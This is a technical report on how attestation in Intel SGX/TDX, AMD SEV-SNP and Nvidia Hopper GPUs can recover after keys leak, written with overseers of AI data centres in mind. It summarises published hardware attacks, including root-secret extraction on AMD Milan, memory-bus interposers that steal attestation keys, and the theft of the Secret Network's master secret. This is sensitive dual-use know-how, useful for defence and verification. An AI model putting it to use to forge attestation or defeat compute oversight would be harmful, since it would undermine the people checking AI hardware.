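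Van Schaik and colleagues measured the time that revocation checks add on a small desktop computer, using Intel's EPID software and lists of up to 50,000 entries. Each listed signature added about 5 milliseconds to signing and 3 milliseconds to verification. Each listed key added 0.4 milliseconds to verification and nothing to signing. The last row of the table is a linear extrapolation from their results.

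| Signatures on the list | Time to sign a report | Time to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 50,000 | 4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 720,000 | 1 hour | 36 minutes |

The researchers realised that an attacker could use this to disrupt attestation. By compromising about 720,000 machines in one group and getting them all revoked, the attacker would force every other machine in the group to spend an hour on each report. Buying that many cheap processors with SGX, at $50 each, would cost $36 million. The attacker could spend less by spreading a virus that extracted keys, or by paying volunteers to run an extraction program on their own computers. Intel could have moved the honest machines to a new group, but only through a BIOS update, which would have taken months to reach them.

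The estimate shows how badly the scheme scaled, but what the attack would have required is uncertain. The paper assumes the attacker publishes the stolen keys, which would have helped Intel. According to Intel, a signature did not go on the signature list if its key was already on the key list, and Intel would remove existing entries once it had the key. With 720,000 keys on the key list, verification would take about five minutes longer and signing would take no longer. To cause the hour-long delay, the attacker would have to keep the keys hidden and let Intel see only signatures. However, Intel also notes that several signatures on the list could come from the same machine without anyone being able to tell, so an attacker might have needed far fewer than 720,000 machines.

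A verifier could avoid the proofs by keeping its own blocklist. For this, the machines had to use a fixed name, agreed with the verifier, instead of choosing *B* at random. The same machine then produced the same *K* each time, so the verifier could recognise a machine it had blocked, but it could also link the reports of every honest machine.

Newer anonymous schemes still have this problem. Jeudy and Sanders cite a recent design, intended to resist quantum computers, that needs nearly 90 seconds and 11.8 megabytes per signature when the list has 1,000 entries. Their own scheme is much more efficient, but each signature must still include some data for every entry.

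### Revoking a certificate

Intel's current scheme uses an ordinary certificate revocation list. Each report comes with a certificate for the machine's PCK, which certifies its attestation keys, and the verifier looks for that certificate on Intel's list. Honest machines don't have to prove anything, and the lookup takes almost no time even if the list is very long. But each report identifies the machine that made it. The owner of a home PC may object to this, but an overseer who needs to know which chips have reported would want it.

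Each PCK certificate covers one machine at one TCB level, so Intel can in principle revoke the certificate for a stolen key without invalidating the same machine's certificate for a later TCB level.

Intel had to use the list in November 2025. The TEE.fail researchers, whose physical attack Intel had announced on 28 October (*TEE.fail*, 2025), had built a bot that produced fake attestation reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation list and told verifiers to download a copy issued after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November. The bot came with a sample verification program that included an older copy of the list, so the program kept accepting the fakes, as any other verifier with an old copy would have.

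Intel knew about this key because the researchers had publicised what they were doing. It asks people to report suspected misuse of keys, but a thief who forges only a few attestation reports may never arouse suspicion.

### The Secret Network

Much is left to do after a verifier blocks vulnerable machines, as the case of the Secret Network shows. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the master secret from this blockchain, whose private contracts are programs that run inside SGX. The network introduced these contracts in September 2020 and had a market value of about $150 million by October 2022.

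To join, a new node created a pair of keys in its enclave and obtained a signed result from Intel's attestation service. The node published the result and its public key on the blockchain. The enclaves of existing nodes checked the result, encrypted the master secret with the new node's public key and published the encrypted copy. The new node decrypted the secret and stored it on disk in a form that only its own enclave could read. It never had to attest again, even after a restart or an update.

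The network's documentation required nodes to use server hardware, so its community believed that ÆPIC Leak, a flaw public since August, did not affect them. Van Schaik and colleagues found that the network also accepted other machines, and that some servers were vulnerable too. They registered a small HPE server, which Intel's service still rated as trusted. A node needed a deposit of about $35,100 to propose new blocks, but the network was designed to send the master secret to any node that passed attestation, so that services such as transaction browsers could query the encrypted data. In *SGX.Fail*, a talk on the research, Genkin and Garman put the cost of joining at less than $1.

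The researchers used the flaw to obtain the key that protected the stored copy of the master secret, then decrypted that copy. They tested the secret only on their own transactions, but it could have revealed every user's account balances and transfers since the network began. The secret did not let them steal funds directly, because the network did not rely on SGX to decide which transactions were valid.

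They told the developers, SCRT Labs, in early October. The table shows what each part of the response achieved.

| Date | Measure | What it prevented | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2022 | Registration freeze: the developers cancelled the credential that new nodes used to reach Intel's attestation service | New machines could not get an attestation result | A vulnerable machine that already had a result could still receive the secret |
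| 2 November 2022 | Allow-list: only processor types without the flaw could register. The network also expelled vulnerable nodes and deleted their secrets | Vulnerable machines could not join or stay | Anyone who had extracted the secret, or kept a copy for later, still had it |
| From 29 November 2022 | Intel began to mark unpatched machines as out of date | Patched machines could rejoin, because attestation could now identify them | Some popular processors had to wait until January 2023 |
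| Later, in version 1.7.1 of the network's software | A new master secret | The old secret could not decrypt new data | The old secret could still decrypt old data |

At the time of the attack, Secret Network had no easy way to change its master secret. The network's *Consensus seed rotation* explains that the secret had stayed the same since launch. During the recovery, the developers had to write the software for replacing it.

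Even the new secret could not protect past transactions, because of how users had encrypted them. The network derived a private number *a* from the master secret and published *aG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. To send a message, a user chose a random number *b*, encrypted the message with a key based on *abG*, and sent *bG* with it. Only someone who knew *a* or *b* could compute *abG*.

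Someone who later learns *a* can multiply it by the *bG* stored with each old message to recover that message's key. Users can't take the messages back, since the blockchain is public and anyone may have copied it. Encrypting the old data again with a new key would protect only the new copy.

SCRT Labs said it was confident that no data had leaked (Secret Network, 2022), but van Schaik and colleagues said users should assume that the privacy of all existing transactions was compromised. Only about 20 vulnerable machines had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own, and SCRT Labs had linked nearly all the others to known participants. It considered attacks that left no registration record theoretically possible but "not plausible".

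The developers' investigation makes a large-scale attack seem less likely, but the researchers' advice is safer because a known participant could also have extracted the secret, and a single copy is enough to read everything. Deleting the secret from an expelled node doesn't help if its operator has already copied the disk.

The network responded faster to later flaws. In August 2023, its members approved an urgent upgrade in a one-day vote to address Downfall, another flaw in Intel processors, and planned to install it the same day (Secret Network, 2023). Before researchers published the WireTap attack in September 2025, the network had already stopped accepting new nodes, limited itself to known ones and, as a precaution, replaced its master secret. Secret Network said it had no evidence that anyone had stolen the secret.

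### Why old reports cannot show which ones were forged

After a recovery, a verifier may have years of stored reports and want to know which were false. The signatures can't help, because every report forged with the real attestation key passes the signature check, as does every genuine one:

P(valid | forged) = P(valid | genuine) = 1.

By Bayes' rule, a valid signature then doesn't change the odds:

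P(forged | valid) = P(forged).

If the verifier thought before checking that 5% of the reports were forged, it should still think so after checking every signature.

Other records can sometimes expose a forged report. For example, the report may be dated to a time when the machine was switched off for repairs, or the machine may seem to have reported from two cities at once. But a report that doesn't conflict with any record could still be forged.

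The only certain evidence that anyone had extracted the Secret Network's master secret came from the researchers themselves, who signed a message with a key derived from it. SGX.Fail offers this message as public proof, which a thief would have no reason to provide.

### Rechecking reports and replacing secrets

The verifier first has to decide when the exposure began. The safest choice is the day the machine first held the exposed key, not the day the flaw became public. Researchers told Intel about ÆPIC Leak on 5 December 2021, eight months before the public learned of it. If new firmware introduced the flaw, the exposure may have begun the day the operator installed that firmware. If the flaw was in the chip from the start, as with Foreshadow, no attestation report from an affected machine is old enough to be safe.

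The verifier should then mark every report from an affected machine since that day as unproven. These reports may still be true, but their signatures no longer support them. In EPID's unlinkable mode, the verifier would have to mark the whole group's reports.

A signature does not prove when a report was signed, so someone with a stolen key can produce a report today that appears to be from last year. The verifier can rely on an old report only if it recorded receiving the report before the exposure began. Reports that list older firmware versions may also be forged on AMD's processors, because newer firmware can compute the keys of older versions and an attacker who takes control of it may be able to use them.

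Next, the verifier lists every secret it sent based on an unproven report. Suppose the company that runs its encrypted AI model on rented servers has given the same decryption key to all three servers, and a new flaw affects two of them.

| Server | Its old reports | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| A: affected, now updated | Unproven since the exposure began | Demands a new report, and sends a new decryption key if the server passes |
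| B: affected, not updated | Unproven since the exposure began | Sends nothing |
| C: never affected | Still good | Sends the new decryption key, because the old one may have leaked from A or B |

Server C needs a new decryption key even though nothing is wrong with it. If each server had its own key and its own encrypted copy of the model, C could keep its current key.

The company must get a new report from each machine before sending it the new decryption key. Each report has to meet the higher minimum version and include a new random number. If the company instead sends the key to every machine it has already accepted, it may also send it to the forger. It also can't encrypt the new key with the old one to protect it in transit, because the forger may have the old key.

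If accepted machines can admit others, as nodes could on the Secret Network, the verifier also has to recheck the machines they admitted. A forger who obtained the master secret could have passed it to machines that never had the flaw, and checking only vulnerable processors would miss them. So the verifier should demand a new report from every machine that needs the new secret, whatever its processor and however it joined.

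## When no update can restore trust

Requiring a new attestation report from every machine helps only if a repaired machine can produce one that a forger can't. A chip whose root secret has leaked can't do this, and neither can a machine with a flaw its maker has decided not to fix. A chip too old for updates will have the same problem once someone finds another serious flaw in it.

### A stolen root secret

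Anyone with an AMD chip's root secret can compute its signing key, the VCEK, for every firmware version. Two teams have extracted this secret from AMD processors, one in 2021 with physical access and the other in 2026 with software alone.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) used fault injection, which disturbs a chip to cause an error at a chosen moment. With about $42 of equipment, the researchers took control of the security processor on Naples, Rome and Milan, the three server generations that then supported SEV. On Milan, this let them compute a valid VCEK for any combination of firmware versions. As proof, they signed the paper's title with extracted keys, and anyone can check the signatures using public keys from AMD's servers.

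An attacker needs physical access only to the chip whose keys they steal, not to the customer's server. With those keys, they can forge attestation reports or pose as a legitimate destination for the customer's virtual machine. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement.

The attack on Milan that Shen and Qin made public in 2026 requires no physical access. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to replace the firmware on its motherboard. A server's operator normally has both and can install the firmware remotely through the server's management controller.

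The first part of the attack, MilanLaunchy, takes over the security processor through the boot ROM flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. The second, BadFuse, extracts the root secret. With that secret, Shen and Qin could forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version, even ones AMD hasn't released.

Suppose a customer requires SEV firmware 24 or later and raises the minimum to 25 when AMD releases that version. The attacker computes the chip's key for version 25, downloads the matching certificate from AMD's key service and passes the check. AMD has no reason to withhold the certificate, since the chip is genuine. The attacker can do the same for every later version, whatever firmware the server is running.

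Each root secret belongs to one chip, so the attacker can impersonate only chips they have attacked. The VLEK may remove this limit. A cloud provider uses the same VLEK across its servers, and according to Shen and Qin, its delivery relies on the chip's VCEK. An attacker with one server's root secret might therefore recover the VLEK for the others, though Shen and Qin don't report testing this.

Shen and Qin ran their experiments on EPYC 7413 processors and claim the result only for Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Genoa and Turin have an extra firmware check that blocks MilanLaunchy. It is unknown whether their root secrets would stay protected if someone took over the security processor another way. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, but they released their code. The 2021 study had already shown that Milan's secret could be extracted by physical means.

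### AMD's response to the Milan attack

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD first set publication for 24 February, then asked them to wait until 12 May because the attack also affected some Threadripper PRO processors. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse on 8 April. According to their paper, AMD replied three weeks later that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". AMD reasoned that the attacker first has to use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

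AMD's security brief *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (12 May 2026) describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is not possible on newer firmware. It doesn't mention BadFuse or the extraction of the root secret.

AMD is right about MilanLaunchy on its own, because the 2021 repair limits an attacker to the old version's keys. But BadFuse gives the attacker the root secret and therefore the newer keys too. The attack doesn't work on newer firmware, but that gives little protection because an operator can put the old firmware back.

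On 11 August 2026, AMD published a further bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. It covers another flaw that Shen had reported, which could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD had released the fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025, before Shen and Qin reported either part of the Milan attack, so the bulletin is not a response to BadFuse.

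Most of the repairs that Shen and Qin propose would help only future chips, because they require changes to the hardware or the boot ROM. One is to protect the stored root secret against any modification after manufacture. Another is to derive keys from the firmware's contents as well as its version number, so that malicious firmware would get a useless key. But a server could then no longer sign with an older version's key while customers fetch new certificates. AMD also couldn't issue several firmware releases under the same version number, since each would produce a different key.

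### Physical attacks on a machine's memory

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt data before it leaves the processor for memory. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed four times that an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, could defeat this protection.

| Attack | Year | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory under SGX and SEV-SNP |
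| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Theft of an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Theft of SGX and TDX attestation keys, and of a signing key from a program protected by SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | Under $200 | Forged TDX reports, and interference with virtual machines under SEV-SNP |

The cost of the Battering RAM hardware comes from KU Leuven, where part of the team works, and the figure for WireTap comes from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. An attacker can reuse the equipment on one machine after another, so for a large operator the main cost of stealing many keys would be labour.

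WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5, which current servers use. Intel lists its fourth and fifth generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every available fix and an attestation result of "up to date". It also obtained the PCK, the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys.

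On AMD, TEE.fail extracted a private signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a protected virtual machine. The key belonged to one program, and TEE.fail did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. The result is still serious because neither careful programming nor AMD's newest defence prevented it. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that OpenSSL's code avoided timing leaks and that they had switched on Ciphertext Hiding, an AMD feature that restricts access to encrypted memory.

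TEE.fail also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, according to a statement from the researchers quoted by SecurityWeek. With stolen Intel keys, the researchers could run GPU work outside any protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation. Replacing the GPU's keys would not have helped, because the stolen keys belonged to the main processor.

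DDRop makes the processor read old data as if it were new. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the encryption in all three systems doesn't guarantee freshness, so the processor can't tell whether the data it reads is current. On TDX, the researchers used this to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. An attacker can install the interposer in minutes, and it runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

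### What the makers promised

Both makers say these attacks are out of scope, meaning they never designed the products to resist them. Intel says its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data, and that it published these limits in 2021. It therefore doesn't plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) for WireTap or Battering RAM.

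AMD takes the same position on Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It plans no mitigation for either and refers to a table in its SEV-SNP technical paper that lists what the design covers.

De Meulemeester and colleagues say the makers left out freshness so that the encryption could handle large cloud workloads. Many customers can also accept these limits, such as a bank that trusts its cloud provider to guard the building but doesn't want the provider's software or other customers to see its data.

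Critics reply that the companies selling these products promise much more. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* quotes AMD's claim that SEV would stop even an "administrator with malicious intentions at a cloud data center", who may well be able to open a server. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that its product protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". The messaging company Signal makes a similar promise about its use of SGX, and the article counts more than a dozen other organisations that give confusing, misleading or false assurances. It also reports that Moore, a security specialist with more than thirty years' experience, was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access altogether.

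The makers' technical documents support their position, but a customer who read only the advertising would expect protection that the products don't have. An overseer checking an AI company's own data centre should go by the technical documents. Intel and AMD exclude attackers who have physical access to the machines, and the company the overseer is worried about has physical access to all of them.

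An out-of-scope flaw doesn't always go without a fix. AMD's bulletin of August 2026 says its flaw fell outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but AMD decided to provide mitigations anyway. For the memory attacks, the available countermeasures are partial:

- **Integrity checks.** Fifth generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 processors have a mode that detects altered memory, and Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. It can't stop TEE.fail, which only reads memory. Old data also remains intact, so an integrity check alone doesn't establish freshness.
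- **Changes to software.** The TEE.fail researchers recommend that developers compensate for the encryption's habit of turning the same data into the same encrypted text. They expect this to be expensive, and each developer would have to do it separately.
- **Tamper-resistant chips.** TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a new line of AMD processors with a sensor layer on the back that stops the chip from starting if someone tampers with it. They are specialised chips for uses such as defence and networking, and samples aren't due until the second half of 2027. The sensor guards the chip itself, whereas an interposer sits outside it.

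SC Media reports that a simple software patch for DDRop isn't feasible. Intel can still run its usual recoveries and issue new keys, but anyone with an interposer and access to the machine can attack those keys too. A verifier therefore can't learn anything about physical attacks from an "up to date" result. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, though a careful attacker would leave little evidence.

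### When the maker stops supporting a chip

Attestation keeps working for a while after Intel stops servicing a processor, because the chip still has its keys and its last certificate. It fails only when a verifier adopts a version table that no longer gives the chip a positive result. A verifier that requests early data could adopt that table on the day Intel publishes it, and one that uses the default data could adopt it about a year later.

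An AMD chip that no longer gets updates can keep meeting an old minimum version until the customer notices that support has ended and decides what to do.

The loss of a positive result doesn't mean that anyone has stolen a key. On the day support ends, the chip is as secure as it was the day before, but nobody will fix the next flaw for it. The SGX.Fail survey gives an idea of how soon that might come. Intel's Skylake, Kaby Lake and Coffee Lake processors each had eight of the flaws it counted over five years, or 1.6 a year. If new flaws appeared independently at that rate, the chance of none appearing in *t* years would be

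P(no new flaw) = *e*⁻¹·⁶ᵗ.

This gives about 20% for one year and 4% for two. The estimate is rough, because researchers tend to lose interest in old chips and many flaws don't expose an attestation key. On the other hand, a flaw that only an attacker has found wouldn't appear in a survey.

### The choices that remain

When the usual recovery fails, a verifier can retire the whole generation of chips, accept them only where someone trustworthy controls access, revoke individual chips, or stop relying on the chips' reports.

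Suppose the problem affects 10,000 servers in five data centres, and the verifier knows of 20 stolen keys. Each server cost $20,000 and has two years left of a five-year working life, so replacing it early wastes $8,000. Guarding and inspecting one data centre costs $3 million a year. These figures are invented to show how the costs compare.

| Choice | Cost over two years | What a good report proves afterwards |
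|---|---|---|
| Retire the generation | $80 million | For the replacement chips, as much as any report from a sound chip |
| Accept the chips only in verified custody | $30 million | That the report is genuine, if nobody could have stolen the key before or during custody |
| Revoke the 20 chips | $160,000 | That the report doesn't come from one of the 20 known stolen keys |
| Stop relying on the reports | Nothing for hardware, plus the cost of other evidence | No more than the operator's own statement |

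Retiring a generation is technically simple on AMD because each generation has its own root certificate. A verifier can refuse every Milan report by refusing Milan's root certificate, without identifying individual chips. But retirement only makes sense if the replacement is better. Replacing Milan with Genoa or Turin deals with the end of support and with the Milan attack, since both block the attack's first part. It does little against interposers, because TEE.fail and DDRop also work on newer servers. A retired chip can still do useful work, so an overseer who refuses its reports also has to find out what happened to it.

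Custody is the most direct answer to interposers, but the verifier also has to know that a report came from a machine in custody. Intel suggests that platform owners show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. TechRadar's *There's a problem with AMD EPYC processors* describes a similar workaround for the 2021 attack, in which the cloud provider checks each attestation against its own list of trusted keys. This check would reject a key stolen from a chip elsewhere. Buhren, one of the researchers behind the attack, confirmed that the workaround would work but stressed that customers would have to trust the provider. An overseer that doesn't trust the provider would have to keep the list and control access itself. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to give customers technical assurance about the data centre where their virtual machine runs.

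It also matters when custody began. If the PCK is the only secret a thief could have taken from an Intel server, a microcode update after custody begins can make the server trustworthy again. Suppose an overseer takes custody of a second-hand server in March and Intel releases new microcode in August. The server then gets a new PCK that the thief never had, and the overseer can refuse the old one. A recovery that changes only the TDX module isn't enough, because it leaves the PCK unchanged.

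For Milan chips, custody would have to start at the factory, because a previous owner may have extracted the root secret, which new firmware can't replace. An administrator can also carry out the attack remotely, so the overseer would have to control who can change the server's firmware as well as guard the hardware. Guarding the hardware may not protect unsupported chips either, since the next flaw may be exploitable through software alone.

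Revoking individual chips affects only a small part of the fleet, but it depends on finding every stolen key. If thieves have stolen *n* keys and the verifier finds each with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that it finds them all is *d*ⁿ. With 20 stolen keys and a 90% chance of finding each one, that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A chip with a leaked root secret also needs a permanent ban, not just the revocation of its current certificate.

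If a verifier stops relying on the reports, the machines can keep working, and their encryption still offers some protection against other customers on the same server. The reports also remain useful for finding honest mistakes. An operator who forgot to update 50 of 10,000 servers will probably still send true reports from them, and the verifier can ask for the update. But the verifier can't treat the other 9,950 reports as proof that those servers are updated.

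## What can be updated and re-keyed on an AI accelerator

Experience with Intel and AMD processors suggests what an AI chip needs to recover from a flaw. A firmware update should give the chip a new attestation key, operators shouldn't be able to reinstall the old firmware, and the chip should ideally be able to get a new identity if its permanent key leaks. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which run much of today's AI, meet some of these conditions, but Nvidia's public documents don't cover others.

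Nvidia first offered confidential computing on its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and later on Blackwell. Much of the design is secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* from patents, open-source drivers and tests on an H100, so some of what follows rests on their deductions.

### How a GPU proves what it is

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private identity key into fuses in each H100. According to Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. A break-in at Nvidia therefore shouldn't expose the private keys, whereas AMD's key service must be able to derive every chip's keys.

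The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it generates each time it fully resets. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. Nvidia certifies the identity key with a chain of certificates that runs up through the provisioner (which certifies individual chips) and the GPU model to Nvidia's root.

A verifier checks this chain of five certificates, using its own copy of the root in case a compromised driver supplies a false one. It also checks with Nvidia's online service that the certificates are still valid. Then it requests the report, which Gu and colleagues found has 64 records, each with a hash of a component or setting. The report also gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. For each, the verifier downloads a signed file of reference values from Nvidia and compares those values with the hashes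 in the report.

Nvidia's files contain exact fingerprints of the firmware, whereas Intel's tables list version numbers. Altered firmware therefore fails Nvidia's check even if its version number is correct. But a version also fails if Nvidia hasn't published reference values for it. One prospective buyer feared this in *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a post on Nvidia's forum about an H200 VBIOS with no matching file.

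Sound hardware can also fail attestation. Some Hopper GPUs did after a repair to their memory channels, because older drivers didn't handle the changed configuration correctly. Nvidia told operators to upgrade the driver and published an advisory they could show their security teams to explain that the failure wasn't a breach.

### Withdrawing a bad version

To withdraw a driver or VBIOS version, Nvidia revokes the certificate for that version's reference values. The verifier checks the certificate's status and rejects the version if the certificate has been revoked. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells affected users to switch to an unrevoked version.

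Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results of each check, a hold produces a warning. The hold could serve as a grace period during which each verifier decides whether to keep accepting the version.

The status service responds in real time, so a verifier that queries it at every check can enforce a withdrawal the same day. With Intel's default data, enforcement takes a year. But some verifiers store the responses. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a service that keeps reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises, for example on a network with no internet connection. Nertney warns that local revocation data may be out of date, and a verifier that used it could accept a version that Nvidia had already withdrawn.

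### Which keys can change

The table compares Hopper with the CPUs.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Nvidia Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does new firmware bring a new key? | Yes, except when only the TDX module changes | Yes | Yes for some firmware, but Nvidia doesn't list which |
| Who certifies it? | Intel certifies the PCK, which certifies the attestation key | AMD | The GPU, with its identity key |
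| Can old firmware return? | A running processor refuses older microcode | On Milan, an operator can reload the old bootloader | Nvidia doesn't support some downgrades, but it is unclear whether the chip blocks them |
| Can a deployed chip get a new permanent secret? | No | No | No |

Gu and colleagues report that the GPU derives its attestation key by mixing a fused secret with measurements of specific firmware. The key's certificate includes a firmware identifier, and the verifier checks that it matches the one in the attestation report, so someone who steals the key for one firmware identifier can't use it to impersonate firmware with a different identifier.

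This works only for firmware that affects the key. Suppose a flaw in the VBIOS exposes the attestation key and the fix changes only the VBIOS. If the key doesn't depend on the VBIOS, the repaired GPU will generate the same key. Anyone who stole the key can then sign a report that lists the new VBIOS, and withdrawing the old version won't stop them. The GPU's boot order suggests that the key depends on the first updatable program its system processor runs, but it is unclear from Nvidia's documents whether the key also depends on the VBIOS.

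According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, BlueField-3, a processor for network cards, generates two certificates at start-up. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first updatable firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. A verifier can therefore tell which updates will change the certificates.

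A GPU certifies its own attestation keys, so after an update, an operator with 10,000 GPUs doesn't have to register them again or download a new certificate for each one. But someone who stole a GPU's identity key could certify an attestation key for any firmware, which would do as much damage as stealing an AMD chip's root secret.

It is also unclear how well the GPU protects the identity key from its own firmware. According to Gu and colleagues, only a security processor called SEC2 has access to the key. They inferred this partly from patents, and Nvidia had said in a talk that a different processor handles attestation. The documents also don't make clear whether updatable code on SEC2 can read the key or can only use it through the hardware. If the code can read the key, a firmware flaw could expose it permanently.

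### Going back to old firmware

Nvidia signs all the GPU's firmware, and the chip checks the signature before running it. A signature alone doesn't prevent a downgrade, because old firmware has a valid signature too. Nertney lists software rollback among the attacks that the H100 should resist, but the white paper doesn't explain how the chip recognises firmware that is too old.

Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that, for operators who use confidential computing, downgrading from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is not supported. "Not supported" could mean that the chip blocks the old firmware or only that Nvidia advises against it. Nvidia says its automotive chips compare the firmware's version with one stored in a fuse and won't start firmware that is too old. The GPU documents describe no such mechanism.

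Part of the GPU's firmware comes with the driver, which loads it each time the GPU starts. Gu and colleagues describe a signature check at this point but do not mention a version check.

A downgrade can be dangerous even though the report would show the old firmware and the verifier would reject it. An operator might use a flaw in the old firmware to extract the identity key and then update again, as with AMD's Naples processors.

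### When an identity key or a product line's key leaks

A deployed GPU can't get a new identity key. If the status check shows that one of a GPU's certificates is no longer valid, Nvidia recommends in its troubleshooting guide that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. It gives the same advice if the GPU's own certificate has expired or is invalid. If the problem is in the reference values for a driver or VBIOS, Nvidia tells users to update.

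BlueField-3 has extra slots where customers can install their own certificate chains. An overseer could use one to vouch for a chip independently of Nvidia. This would not fix a leaked key if the new certificate covered the same key, and Nvidia's page doesn't show whether each slot can have its own key.

If the provisioner's signing key leaked instead, the GPUs' own keys would still be secret, but the thief could certify identity keys for GPUs that don't exist. Nvidia could revoke the provisioner's certificate. Because verifiers check every certificate in the chain, they would then reject the fake GPUs and every real GPU under that certificate.

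Recovery might still be possible without replacing any hardware. Nvidia keeps the public half of each identity key, so it could issue new certificates from its manufacturing records, which wouldn't include the invented GPUs. But Nvidia's public documents don't describe this procedure. Verifiers also normally get the identity certificate from the GPU itself, so operators would need a way to install the new one or supply it separately. If the root key leaked, every verifier would also have to replace its copy of the root certificate.

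The number of chips affected depends on how many share a provisioner. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists more than one issuing certificate for a single model of switch tray, which contains the chips that connect GPUs. If a million GPUs shared one issuing certificate, revoking it would make verifiers reject all of them. If they were split equally among 20 certificates, revoking one would affect 50,000.

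### Dependence on the host CPU

Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's CPU. This virtual machine configures the GPU, holds the keys to its encrypted connection with the GPU, and normally collects the GPU's report. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Intel likewise says that trust in the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE.

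On a Blackwell server with an Intel CPU, the verifier checks both the GPU's own report and a TDX report on the virtual machine, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and which firmware and settings it has. The verifier needs the TDX report to find out which software is using the GPU.

An operator with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU's report and attach a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere. TEE.fail demonstrated that an attacker can pass off another computer's GPU report as their own. A cryptographic link between the two reports wouldn't prevent this by itself, because the forger writes the CPU's report and can make it match any GPU report they can obtain.

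A CPU flaw doesn't let anyone forge the GPU's signature. An overseer could still learn that a particular GPU exists and which firmware it has, but not which computer it is in or what it is computing.

In a mode that Nvidia (2025) calls Protected PCIe, eight Hopper GPUs and four switch chips belong to a single virtual machine. If the CPU's report is unreliable, so is the evidence of what all eight GPUs are doing. An operator therefore has to complete the CPU's TCB recovery before new GPU reports can make that evidence reliable again.

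The CPU is also easier to attack with an interposer than the H100, because the CPU's memory is in separate modules, while the H100's is in the same package as its processor. Nvidia doesn't encrypt this in-package memory and considers it safe from common physical tools such as interposers, although a laboratory that could open the package might still reach it.

### GPU flaws that changed attested firmware

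Since the start of 2025, Nvidia's security notices have covered flaws in both the VBIOS and the driver, the two components with reference values. Three examples show what operators had to update.

| Flaw | Component | Possible effect | Severity out of 10 | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0141, in a March 2025 alert | Hopper VBIOS | A customer using the GPU could make it stop working | 6.8 | Firmware 1.3.0 to 1.5.0 |
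| CVE-2025-23301, September 2025 | Hopper and Blackwell VBIOS | An attacker could set an unsafe level of debugging access | 4.2 | Hopper firmware up to 1.7.1, Blackwell firmware up to 1.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-24187, May 2026 | Linux driver | An attacker could run code and gain further privileges | 8.8 | Depends on the driver series |

The UAE Cyber Security Council gives the details of the first flaw and lists firmware 1.6.0 as the fix. For the second, CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) gives the Hopper versions and RedGem's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) adds those for Blackwell. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that the third was the worst of 14 flaws that Nvidia fixed together.

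None of these descriptions mentions the theft of an attestation or identity key. The published rating for the unsafe debugging access flaw lists no loss of confidentiality, although such access sounds as though it could expose secrets. These notices therefore include no known GPU equivalent of Foreshadow, but researchers have had far less time and information to look for one.

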